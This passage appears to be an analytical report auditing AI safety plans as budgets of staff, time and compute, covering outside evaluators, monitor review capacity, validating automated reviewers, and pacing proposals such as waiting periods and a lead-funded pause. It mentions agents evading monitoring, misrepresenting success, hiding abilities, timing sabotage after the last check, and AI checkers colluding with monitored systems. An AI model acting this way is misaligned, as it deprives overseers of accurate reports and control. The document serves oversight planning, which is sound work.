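Two of the companies have named evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, with Hugging Face among several organisations in early talks. OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI presents this programme as fulfilling its commitment under the accord. The published dates for Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX do not include evaluators' names.

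METR is on both lists. It has also piloted risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it lists a partnership with the UK AI Security Institute and technical assistance to the European AI Office. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed four developers over the same month. It plans to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and has provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring again.

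If all six companies wanted six full-time evaluators at once, they would need 36. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI supply at most 12, and teams of six at the other four companies would take 24 more people. Transluce, Goodfire, SecureBio and Accenture add an unknown number of evaluators, so these figures don't prove a shortage.

Evaluators are unlikely to recruit that many in time. The White House published the dates on December 3, which left four weeks. METR puts candidates through a combination of coding tests, take-home tasks, interviews and work trials. It says its base salaries are competitive with those of top AI labs. Auditors who start by the deadline will therefore come mostly from existing staff. Accenture can probably reassign people faster than a small nonprofit can hire them, but Anthropic also wants evaluators who understand how tests of frontier models go wrong,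 which many consultants would have to learn first.

The assessments may also finish too late for the January board meetings, so boards may have to review compliance before they see the main results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December, which should end in mid-January and leave little time to write a report. Apollo's four-month assessment can't end before mid-March. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish.

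Governments compete for the same skills. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, agreed in May to examine new models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). A draft federal bill, which the accounting firm EY summarised in June, would require third-party audits of frontier developers. An auditor should test a staffing plan with and without that requirement.

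### Independence and access

Many people who know enough to evaluate a frontier developer have worked for one, own shares in one or hope to join one. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods before people move between an evaluator and a company. Transluce's staff also need approval from OpenAI, which can reject them over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest.

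Each rule reduces the number of people available:

usable evaluators = qualified people × share without conflicts × share the company approves × share who are free

Of 100 qualified people, suppose 60 percent have no conflict of interest. If the company approves 90 percent of those, and half of the people it approves are available, it can use 27. These percentages are invented, and the real ones differ by company, since a former OpenAI employee might be acceptable at Anthropic.

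The result depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, partly because METR has too few staff and partly because of personal ties. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work from the same research centre as METR. Gyges argues that METR's staff might have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, which normally treat having lived with or dated someone being audited as a conflict. If a similar rule cut the share of people without conflicts from 60 to 40 percent, the company could use only 18 people.

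METR's conduct at Anthropic is some evidence against the idea that such ties make it harmless to the company. It publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work, which takes extra labour. Gyges's other objection is harder to answer, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

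Payment creates a similar difficulty. METR took no money from Anthropic for the acceleration assessment, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, although both accept free computing. At the $500,000 a year assumed earlier for a safety specialist, METR's 28 person-weeks would have cost about $270,000. Donors or other funders have to cover such costs, so the amount of evaluation done without company payment depends on how much they give. If companies paid instead, evaluators could hire more people but would come to depend on the companies they assess for income.

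More evaluators won't help if the company doesn't let them see enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for these assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. Transluce said its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

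Evaluators also use the developer's time. OpenAI's staff have to approve requests for access, answer questions and check reports for confidential information. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If each week of an evaluator's work took a quarter of a week from OpenAI's staff, Apollo's 104 person-weeks would take 26 person-weeks of OpenAI's time. Much of that would probably come from its own safety researchers, who also have models to test.

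## Constraints that appear only when budgets are combined

Outside assessments and model testing compete for the same safety researchers, so each limits the other. This constraint and five others like it are easy to overlook in a safety plan. The example plans here are invented, but published figures suggest that developers already face some version of most of these conflicts.

### When use grows faster than review

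A company expects sessions with its AI agents to triple every year. Its safety team expects to raise review capacity by half every year, through hiring and better tools. The monitoring plan keeps the flag rate at one session in 1,000, and the company promises that a person will examine every flagged session. By the reviewer formula, the team can keep up only if

new flag rate ÷ old flag rate = growth in capacity ÷ growth in sessions = 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5

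The flag rate therefore has to halve every year. If agents were also doing longer tasks, so that each case took twice as long to review, the flag rate would have to fall to a quarter. The company could instead give up one of the other three assumptions, because the four form a minimal conflicting set.

A company can halve its flag rate by making the monitor less sensitive, but it will miss more harmful sessions. In this illustration, one session in 10,000 is harmful. The monitor scores each session for suspicion, and the scores of harmful and harmless sessions form two bell curves of equal width, with means four standard deviations apart.

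| Year | Sessions per day | Cases reviewers can take | Harmful sessions | Share of harmful sessions flagged | Harmful sessions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1,000 | 100 | 81 percent | 19 |
| 1 | 3 million | 1,500 | 300 | 75 percent | 76 |
| 2 | 9 million | 2,250 | 900 | 67 percent | 298 |
| 3 | 27 million | 3,375 | 2,700 | 57 percent | 1,153 |

Over three years, sessions grow 27-fold and missed cases about 60-fold, although the monitor is as accurate as before. In the fourth year there are 8,100 harmful sessions a day, but reviewers have time for only about 5,060 cases. Even with a perfect monitor, more than a third of the harmful sessions would go unreviewed.

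Anthropic already sends a far smaller share of sessions to people than this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) estimates that the company's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People read about 50 of them, or at most one in a million. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, clearing them at that pace would take almost two years. But Anthropic may be able to review many more than it does now. At 30 minutes each, ten full-time reviewers could get through 5,000 in about six weeks, which would still be slow in an emergency.

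A second automated check can relieve some of the pressure. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, used leading models to audit agent transcripts that METR's reviewers had labelled. When set to flag 5 percent of harmless transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all attempts to cheat on a task and about 80 percent of cases where an agent hid its abilities. At 27 million sessions a day, that rate would produce 1.35 million false alarms, so these auditors couldn't replace the first monitor.

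The reviewers could, however, read what the auditor flags. Suppose that in year 3 the monitor goes back to flagging one session in 1,000, which gives 27,000 cases, about 2,190 of them harmful. An auditor with those error rates would send the reviewers about 1,750 harmful sessions and 1,240 harmless ones, which they have time to read. About 950 harmful sessions would get through instead of 1,150. This modest gain depends on the monitor and the auditor making unrelated errors.

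When agents work on long tasks, the company can also choose when people check them. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, show that a fixed number of human checks do the most good if they start early and the gaps between them never shrink. Their proof assumes that an agent drifts further from what the person wants the longer it works alone, and that later checks take more effort because there is more to read.

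*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for early checks. It used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Half of the errors entered in the first 18 percent of the run. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Something flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, but no response removed the error, so a company also needs someone to act on its flags. These errors were mostly ordinary mistakes, however, and an agent that intended sabotage could wait until after the last check.

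### Proving that an automated reviewer works

Replacing the reviewers with software would end the conflict over growth. A careful company would first want to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the software misses fewer than one harmful session in 1,000. It would also want to test the software on real sessions, labelled by its existing staff.

If the software misses a share *p* of harmful sessions, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent ones is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To rule out a miss rate of *p* with 95 percent confidence, the company needs enough cases to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

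n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

This is the rule of three, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. To bound the miss rate at 0.1 percent, the company needs 2,995 harmful sessions with no misses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising this kind of bound. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the same figure for software that reads financial documents.

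The company should budget for more than the minimum of 2,995 cases, because a single miss raises the number needed to about 4,740. Software that misses one case in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would get through 2,995 cases without a miss only 22 percent of the time. Testing for several kinds of misbehaviour requires more cases still. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) divides the 5 percent chance of error equally among all the claims an audit makes. With ten kinds of misbehaviour, each would need about 5,300 cases, or 53,000 in total.

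Finding the cases is harder than running the test. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample needs about 30 million sessions to contain 3,000 harmful ones. Labelling the whole sample at 30 minutes per session would take 15 million hours, a year's work for about 7,800 people. The company would need thousands more reviewers to prove that the software works, but it wanted the software because it couldn't hire enough reviewers.

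Labelling mistakes increase the required sample further. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that reviewers who miss half of all violations must read about 120 transcripts to show that fewer than 5 percent contain one, compared with about 60 for reviewers who catch every violation. By the same reasoning, the 30 million sessions would become 60 million.

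Random sampling is more practical for common misbehaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2 percent, and of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2 percent. At that rate, finding 3,000 cases of either behaviour would take 150,000 sessions and 75,000 hours of labelling, or about 39 people working for a year.

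Developers construct test cases for misbehaviour that is rare. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The blogger Willison explains that each tester worked through a session in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one permission request. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands. Auto mode, in which software decides whether the coding agent may run a command without asking the user, would have blocked 89 percent.

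The software's 11 percent miss rate is more than 100 times the 0.1 percent limit, but it did far better than the people. A company could relieve the conflict by requiring the software to beat its current reviewers. A few dozen cases could show this if the difference were as large as it was here. This standard is weak if the current reviewers are poor. The people in this comparison were paid testers who approved commands while they worked, so trained safety staff might do better.

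Constructed cases may be easier for the software than real ones. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich tested auto mode on 128 scenarios with ambiguous instructions, such as requests to clean up old files or cancel jobs. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions it should have stopped. Many of them were edits to project files, which auto mode allowed without any check. The two tests may have used different versions of the software, but the difficulty of the cases probably explains much of the gap between 11 and 81 percent. A test on 3,000 obvious cases would therefore show little about how auto mode handles subtle ones.

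Constructed cases also tend to resemble each other, while the rule of three assumes that they are independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns against counting repeated attempts at a few tasks as independent trials, and notes that one result reported by OpenAI came from many attempts at a single task. Suppose a company writes 30 scenarios and makes 100 variations of each. If the results within a scenario have a correlation of only 0.1, a standard formula from survey research gives

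3,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 275

independent cases. Catching all 3,000 would then show only that the miss rate is below about 1.1 percent. Pistillo and colleagues add that such tests probably overstate real performance, because people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test.

A harder case can provide more evidence. Kaur's analysis implies that if a poor reviewer would miss 90 percent of a set of cases and a good one 10 percent, each catch multiplies the odds that the reviewer is good by nine. The company would need about 4,400 trials to learn as much from a test that a bad system fails 0.1 percent of the time and a good one 0.05 percent. But someone has to know beforehand how good and poor reviewers perform on the hard cases, and the result doesn't measure how often the software would miss something in real use. A company could combine hard cases with a random sample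 of real sessions, and keep people reviewing the kinds of harm for which it has neither.

### Why 100 new reviewers add only 30

Suppose the company keeps its human reviewers and doubles the team from 100 to 200 in January. Its monitoring plan also doubles the number of reviews in January. But newcomers work at half speed at first, and each takes a fifth of an experienced colleague's time. In terms of fully trained reviewers,

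capacity = experienced reviewers + newcomers × (newcomer's speed − share of a colleague's time)

With these numbers, capacity during training is 100 + 100 × (0.5 − 0.2), or 130 reviewers, which is 70 fewer than the team needs. If training takes three months, a backlog of 210 reviewer-months builds up. The 200 trained reviewers can then just keep up with new cases, so they never clear the backlog.

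Reaching a capacity of 200 immediately would require hiring 333 newcomers, who would take up two-thirds of their experienced colleagues' time. Hiring can even reduce capacity at first. If newcomers worked at a tenth of full speed, the team of 200 people would do the work of 90.

The closest established finding is Brooks's law, a 1970s observation from software engineering that adding people to a late project makes it later. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) attributes this to communication, which grows with the square of the team's size. Doubling a team from 100 to 200 people raises the number of pairs who might need to talk from 4,950 to 19,900. Reviewers mostly handle separate cases, so training is probably a bigger burden for them than communication. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that review teams can't grow quickly during an incident. The half speed and the fifth of a colleague's time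 are still guesses, though, and a company would have to replace them with figures from its own records.

The simplest solution is to hire three months earlier. The team's capacity during training would then be 130 while its workload was still 100, and the company would pay three extra months of salaries. This works only if the company can forecast the growth. Hiring four groups of 25 over the year would put less strain on colleagues, but capacity would be lower in every quarter than if all 100 had started together.

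### Costlier tests and more frequent releases

A safety team may want tests that are ten times as thorough, while the product team wants to release models twice as often. If the more thorough tests cost ten times as much, doing both multiplies the yearly testing bill by 20. Auditing four releases a year with the $160,000 set of audits described earlier would cost $640,000, while auditing eight at $1.6 million each would cost $12.8 million.

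A frontier developer could afford that, but its evaluators might run out of time. Suppose checking the results of one evaluation takes them a week, and that this time also grows tenfold. They would need ten weeks per model, but a new model would arrive every six and a half weeks.

Both increases are plausible. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of tasks models can complete has been doubling about every four months. If testers lengthen their tasks to match, and token use rises as AISI found, the cost per task would grow tenfold in 13 to 19 months at constant prices. On the pace of releases, Pistillo and colleagues cite four Anthropic system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, from February to June 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's view that AI itself explains much of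 the company's faster progress, so the pace could increase further.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide whether the model could automate research. Anthropic's problem was that its tests were too easy, but a developer that couldn't pay for longer tests would end up in the same position.

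A developer can save money by fully testing only its major releases. If two of the eight releases got the new tests and the other six got the old ones, the bill would be 6.5 times the original instead of 20 times. Someone would have to decide which releases were minor before testing them, and a supposedly minor update could have a dangerous new ability.

### How much AI can speed up safety research

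Many plans rely on AI to do safety research, so that it keeps pace with research on capabilities. They may also promise that people will choose the research questions and check the results. How far those promises conflict depends on how much of the work stays with people. Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl formulated in 1967 for computers that split work among several processors, gives the overall speed-up:

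speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ a)

Here *h* is the share of the original work that people must still do at their old speed, and *a* is how many times faster AI does the rest. If people must do 30 percent, the speed-up cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, however fast the AI becomes. The table compares this with capability research that needs people for only 10 percent of the work, also an invented figure.

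| Speed-up of the AI's part | Safety research, 30 percent human | Capability research, 10 percent human |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 2.7 times | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 3.3 times | 9.2 times |
| Unlimited | 3.3 times | 10 times |

Capability research may well need less human work than safety research because its results are often easier to score. If so, the same AI tools would help capability research more, and the gap would widen as the tools improved. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, Claude has to make a small training program run faster, which is easier to measure than whether a model is honest. By April 2026 it had achieved a 52-fold speed-up, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

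Anthropic has already met this limit in its own engineering. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human code review became "a new bottleneck". The company cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding that Claude spends about 80 percent of its session time waiting for people. If all that waiting were unavoidable, an infinitely fast Claude would make the work only 1.25 times as fast. Much of the waiting is probably avoidable, since a person may be busy with something else.

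Experiments also limit the speed-up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that it takes a long time to learn whether an algorithmic improvement helped. If waiting for experiments made up another 10 percent of the original time and nobody could shorten it, the maximum speed-up would fall from 3.3 to 2.5.

The limit could also be higher than Amdahl's law suggests, because the law assumes that extra AI work can't make up for scarce human work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has a more general version, which implies

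maximum speed-up = h<sup>−1 ÷ (1 − σ)</sup>

where σ measures how easily one kind of work can substitute for another. If σ is 0, the result is Amdahl's 3.3. If σ is 0.5, the maximum is 11. Researchers might, for example, run so many more experiments that choosing them carefully mattered less. A plan that depends on the higher limit needs evidence that safety research works this way.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions a different way around this limit, Gustafson's law, which is to use the extra capacity to do more work in the same time. A safety team could run 100 variations of an experiment instead of one and learn more from each project, but it might still not finish the project before the next model came out.

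The main objection to the 30 percent figure is that AI can take over the checking too. If it took over half of the human work, the limit would double to 6.7, and at nine-tenths it would be 33. Anthropic found that its automated code reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that caused past incidents on its website. In one safety project, its agents designed and ran all the experiments on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the performance gap in a combined 800 hours, while two researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week.

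People still chose the project's question and wrote its scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than its researchers. Its best model did so 64 percent of the time when the researcher had gone off course, but models did so only about 20 percent of the time when the researcher had chosen well. Pistillo and colleagues warn that an AI checker could share the blind spots of the system it checks, or even collude with it.

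The company would also have to validate an automated checker, and do so again whenever the model behind it changed. With eight releases a year and 3,000 new cases for each, people would have to prepare 24,000 cases a year. At 30 minutes per case, that is full-time work for about six people, far less than 30 percent of a large research programme. So where people can construct realistic cases, such as dangerous commands, automating the checks could raise the limit substantially. But it is much harder to write 3,000 flawed safety studies with mistakes as subtle as those a capable AI might make.

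## Two published plans put through the audit

Two plans from 2026 aim to give people more time to check what AI is doing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would make companies wait before using a new model to build the next one. The AI Futures Project published a research roadmap for a company that is slightly ahead of its rivals and could use that lead to pause. Both plans depend mainly on calendar time. An audit may find a contradiction, where a plan's own figures can't all be true, or a gap, where the answer depends on a figure the plan leaves out.

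### Amodei's waiting period

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a general pause and outlined a law instead. Under this law, frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing, and give evaluators inside the company roughly the same access as employees. They would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. The government could block training or deployment that posed an unacceptable risk.

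Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the passages that contain most of the plan's figures.

| Part of the plan | Stated | Missing | Auditor's assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend | Which models it covers, when the clock starts | The clock starts when training ends | 60 to 90 days for testing, unless the agency extends it |
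| Outside testing | Mandatory | Length of a round, what counts as passing | Three weeks per round | Two rounds in 60 days, four in 90 |
| Risk assessments | At the start of each training run and each internal deployment | Work per assessment, models per year | Eight models a year, each deployed once | 16 assessments a year |
| Evaluators inside companies | Roughly employee-like access | Number of people | 16 testers instead of 30 | One round in 60 days, two in 90 |
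| Anthropic's own trial | 14 days | Which tests to run in that time | Three weeks per round | No complete round |

Sixteen assessments a year would be four to eight times the number of Risk Reports Anthropic now schedules. But the assessments might be much shorter, and the company would need only four if only two of the eight models counted as new frontier models.

### How many rounds of testing fit

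Amodei describes the wait as a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction, and doesn't call it a testing period. But the company and its outside testers would presumably use the time to examine the model. The number of complete rounds of testing, fixing and retesting is

rounds = waiting period ÷ length of a round, rounded down

METR's evaluations take one to two weeks, so three weeks is a plausible length for a round that also includes fixes and a retest. Two rounds fit into 60 days with 18 days left over, and four fit into 90 days with six left. The number of rounds that fit depends heavily on how long each one takes.

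| Length of a round | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2 rounds | 8 rounds | 12 rounds |
| 2 weeks | 1 round | 4 rounds | 6 rounds |
| 3 weeks | none | 2 rounds | 4 rounds |
| 5 weeks | none | 1 round | 2 rounds |

A round would take five weeks if the tests lasted the 20 business days in the EU's code and the fixes took another week.

Whether two rounds are enough depends on what the testers find. If each round has a one-in-two chance of revealing something serious enough to require another, the company finishes within two rounds 75 percent of the time and within four rounds 94 percent of the time. If the chance is three in four, those figures fall to 44 and 68 percent. To be at least 95 percent sure of finishing, the company would need 105 days in the first case and 231 in the second. These figures treat the rounds as independent, which real rounds aren't,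 since a problem that survives one fix may well survive the next.

Staff and computing power can also limit the number of rounds. The earlier red-team example needed 60 person-weeks of testing per round. Thirty people with the right mix of skills could do that in two weeks, which leaves a week for fixes. The 16 testers in that example would need four weeks, because only five of them could do the 20 person-weeks of machine-learning tests. Each round would then take five weeks, including the week for fixes. A 60-day wait, two complete rounds and a team of 16 therefore form a minimal conflicting set. The company could resolve the conflict by extending the wait to 70 days, settling for one round or adding testers.

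A shortage of chips would have much the same effect. In the earlier example of 1,000 evaluation runs, the computation took 20 hours with 100 runs at a time and 200 hours with ten. If the three-week estimate for a round is based on 100 runs at a time but the company provides chips for only ten, the test and the retest each take 7.5 days longer. The round then takes 36 days instead of 21, so only one fits into 60 days and two into 90.

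The testers may also have several models to examine at once. With eight new models a year and a wait of 60 to 90 days, an average of 1.3 to 2 models would be waiting at any time. If only two models a year were strong enough to trigger the rule, the average would be at most 0.5. Where the rule sets the threshold for "significantly" stronger could therefore change the staffing requirement by a factor of four.

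### When the clock starts

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, lists three things that a waiting rule has to specify: how long the wait is, what it blocks, and when it begins. In annawang's own version, the developer files a digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor. Until a set number of days has passed, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, the company may use that version only for safety testing.

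Under such a rule, a fix that changes the weights would create a new version with its own wait. If the company finished a fix on day 35 of a 60-day wait, it couldn't use the repaired model until day 95. That gives testers more time, but it also gives the company a reason to avoid fixing small problems. If a fix didn't restart the wait, a company could change the model on day 59 and use the new version the next day with almost no testing. Amodei's outline doesn't specify whether a fix would restart the wait.

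The government would also need time to make decisions. Amodei wants any decision to block a model to follow a well-defined administrative process. If that process took 30 days of the wait, testers could complete one three-week round in a 60-day wait and two in a 90-day wait.

The audit of the testing schedule finds a gap but no contradiction, because Amodei promises no particular number of rounds. He partly addresses the problem by letting an agency lengthen the wait substantially. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting federal law to be primarily a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Companies could fit in more rounds by testing earlier versions during training. None of this settles what a model has to do to pass. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, but expects contested judgement calls because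 the science of assessing these risks is still immature.

### Why a six-week delay may gain only days

Anthropic has also voluntarily postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, for its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company will wait until at least January so that it can address safety and security concerns. The delay is at least six weeks, but Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

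The project's model forecasts AI progress partly from effective compute. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain how they estimate the amount needed to automate coding. Their preferred method starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. They subtract 1 from the uplift, estimate how often the remainder doubles, and extend the trend until AI is so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. For example, an uplift of 2 would become 3, then 5, then 9.

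For the delay estimate, the forecasters postponed the pretraining run in the model but let the rest of the company's research continue. Anthropic's researchers still have their existing models and can keep improving algorithms, so the company loses only the extra speed that the new model would have given them. A simple formula, much cruder than the project's model, gives a sense of the size:

days lost = length of delay × g ÷ (1 + g)

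Here g is the fractional increase in research speed from the new model. If the model makes research 6 percent faster, a 42-day delay sets research back by 42 × 0.06 ÷ 1.06, or about 2.4 days. If it makes research 50 percent faster, the same delay sets research back by 14 days. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much each new model helps researchers, which outsiders can't easily measure. Lifland thinks the project's figure is slightly too low.

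The delay gives Anthropic's security and alignment staff six more weeks before this training run, enough for two three-week rounds of work. But if the model is right, the delay gives everyone only two or three more days before dangerous capabilities arrive. An auditor should count the six weeks towards tasks that must precede the training run, and the two or three days towards tasks that must precede those capabilities.

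### How much time the waits would add

Anthropic's other voluntary step, an experiment, is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. That leaves time for one METR-style evaluation but probably not for a fix and a retest.

Lifland estimates how much such waits would slow AI progress if companies used them throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the same effect in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

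| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI research fully automated (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a wait of 60 days |

The total delay can exceed a single wait because the company waits again for each new model. But it is less than the sum of the waits, because researchers keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six full 14-day waits would total 84 days, more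 than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate.

Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. Lifland also generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. If it covered only models with significantly greater capabilities, as Amodei proposes, the delay would probably be shorter.

Gould and Bostock compare these delays with Amodei's September essay, where he wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. If an audit required one extra year, a 60-day wait would provide about a third of it. If the trend in Gould and Bostock's two results continues, a company would have to wait about six months per model to gain a year. This shortfall is the closest Amodei's plan comes to a contradiction, but he didn't promise that the wait alone would gain a year, and his outline also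 lets the agency extend the wait and the government block models. Lifland would rather cap the compute for capability research, which Dean and Larsen estimated could gain a year.

Lifland's disagreement with Amodei goes further, because Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If an auditor required a slowdown that long, all of the modelled waits would be far too short. Amodei could reply that the requirement is wrong, since he believes companies can make the risk very small with the right choices. The auditor can calculate the consequences of either belief, but the audit can't show which is correct.

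### Spending a lead on a pause

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommended in July that the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen's alignment roadmap, published with the scenario, addresses a less favourable case in which governments have made no such deal and a responsible company leads its rivals by 1 to 12 months. They call the roadmap a very rough draft that readers should treat as internal research notes, and the *AI 2040* website lists it under "Speculative Analysis". A missing figure is therefore less serious here than in a company's commitments, and can be addressed in the next draft.

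In the roadmap, the company keeps improving its models until they are capable enough to do the remaining safety research themselves, provided people can trust them. It then stops improving their general abilities and works on making them trustworthy. After this pause, it hands them the job of developing their successors. The pause will probably use most of the lead. The company keeps the rest so the AI systems have time to proceed safely after the handover.

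*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) explains that the company would pause this late so that researchers could use AI close to superintelligence to help with the safety work. An earlier pause would use up the same lead with less capable AI.

The time budget is

time already lost + pause + reserve ≤ lead

where time already lost is any part of the lead that the company used up before the pause, for instance on earlier delays.

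| Part of the plan | Stated | Missing | Auditor's assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 1 to 12 months | How accurately the company can measure it | Known exactly, none lost before the pause | 30 to 365 days |
| Pause | Most of the lead | Exact share | Four-fifths | 24 to 292 days |
| Reserve | Some of the lead | Minimum length | One-fifth | 6 to 73 days |
| Human understanding | May limit research | Share of the work people must do | 10 to 30 percent | Research at most 3.3 to 10 times as fast |
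| Research before the handover | Enough to make the AI systems trustworthy | Amount | Two years at today's pace | A lead of at least 3 to 9 months |

The shortest lead allows a 24-day pause, enough for one three-week round of testing and fixing, while the longest allows a 292-day pause, enough for 13 rounds. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) used a narrower range of leads for a similar plan, two to nine months, which would allow a pause of 49 to 219 days.

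The reserve could create a contradiction for companies with short leads. If the AI systems needed at least 30 days after the handover regardless of the lead, a company with a one-month lead would have no time to pause. The roadmap sets no such minimum, so it could let a company with a short lead accept a shorter reserve. It would then have to explain what the AI systems could usefully do in six days.

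The company also has to estimate its lead without seeing its rivals' unreleased models. If it believes it is six months ahead, it will plan a pause of 146 days and a reserve of 37. If the true lead is four months, or 122 days, a rival will catch up 24 days before the pause ends. Planning for the four-month case would limit the pause to 97 days. Rivals may also speed up as their own AI improves. At twice their present pace, they would close a six-month gap in three months.

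### When people must understand the results

Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to limit progress by the time of the pause. The company would have to hold its AI systems back until people understood the systems' research well enough to be confident it was correct. Stronger AI wouldn't help much at that stage, which is one reason Greenblatt and Larsen would pause there.

By Amdahl's law, with h as the human share of the original work, this limits how much research the company can complete, measured in months at today's pace:

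research completed ≤ length of pause ÷ h

| Lead | Pause | Reserve | Most research possible if people do 30 percent | Most research possible if people do 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 24 days | 6 days | 2.7 months | 8 months |
| 3 months | 73 days | 18 days | 8 months | 2 years |
| 6 months | 146 days | 37 days | 16 months | 4 years |
| 12 months | 292 days | 73 days | 2.7 years | 8 years |

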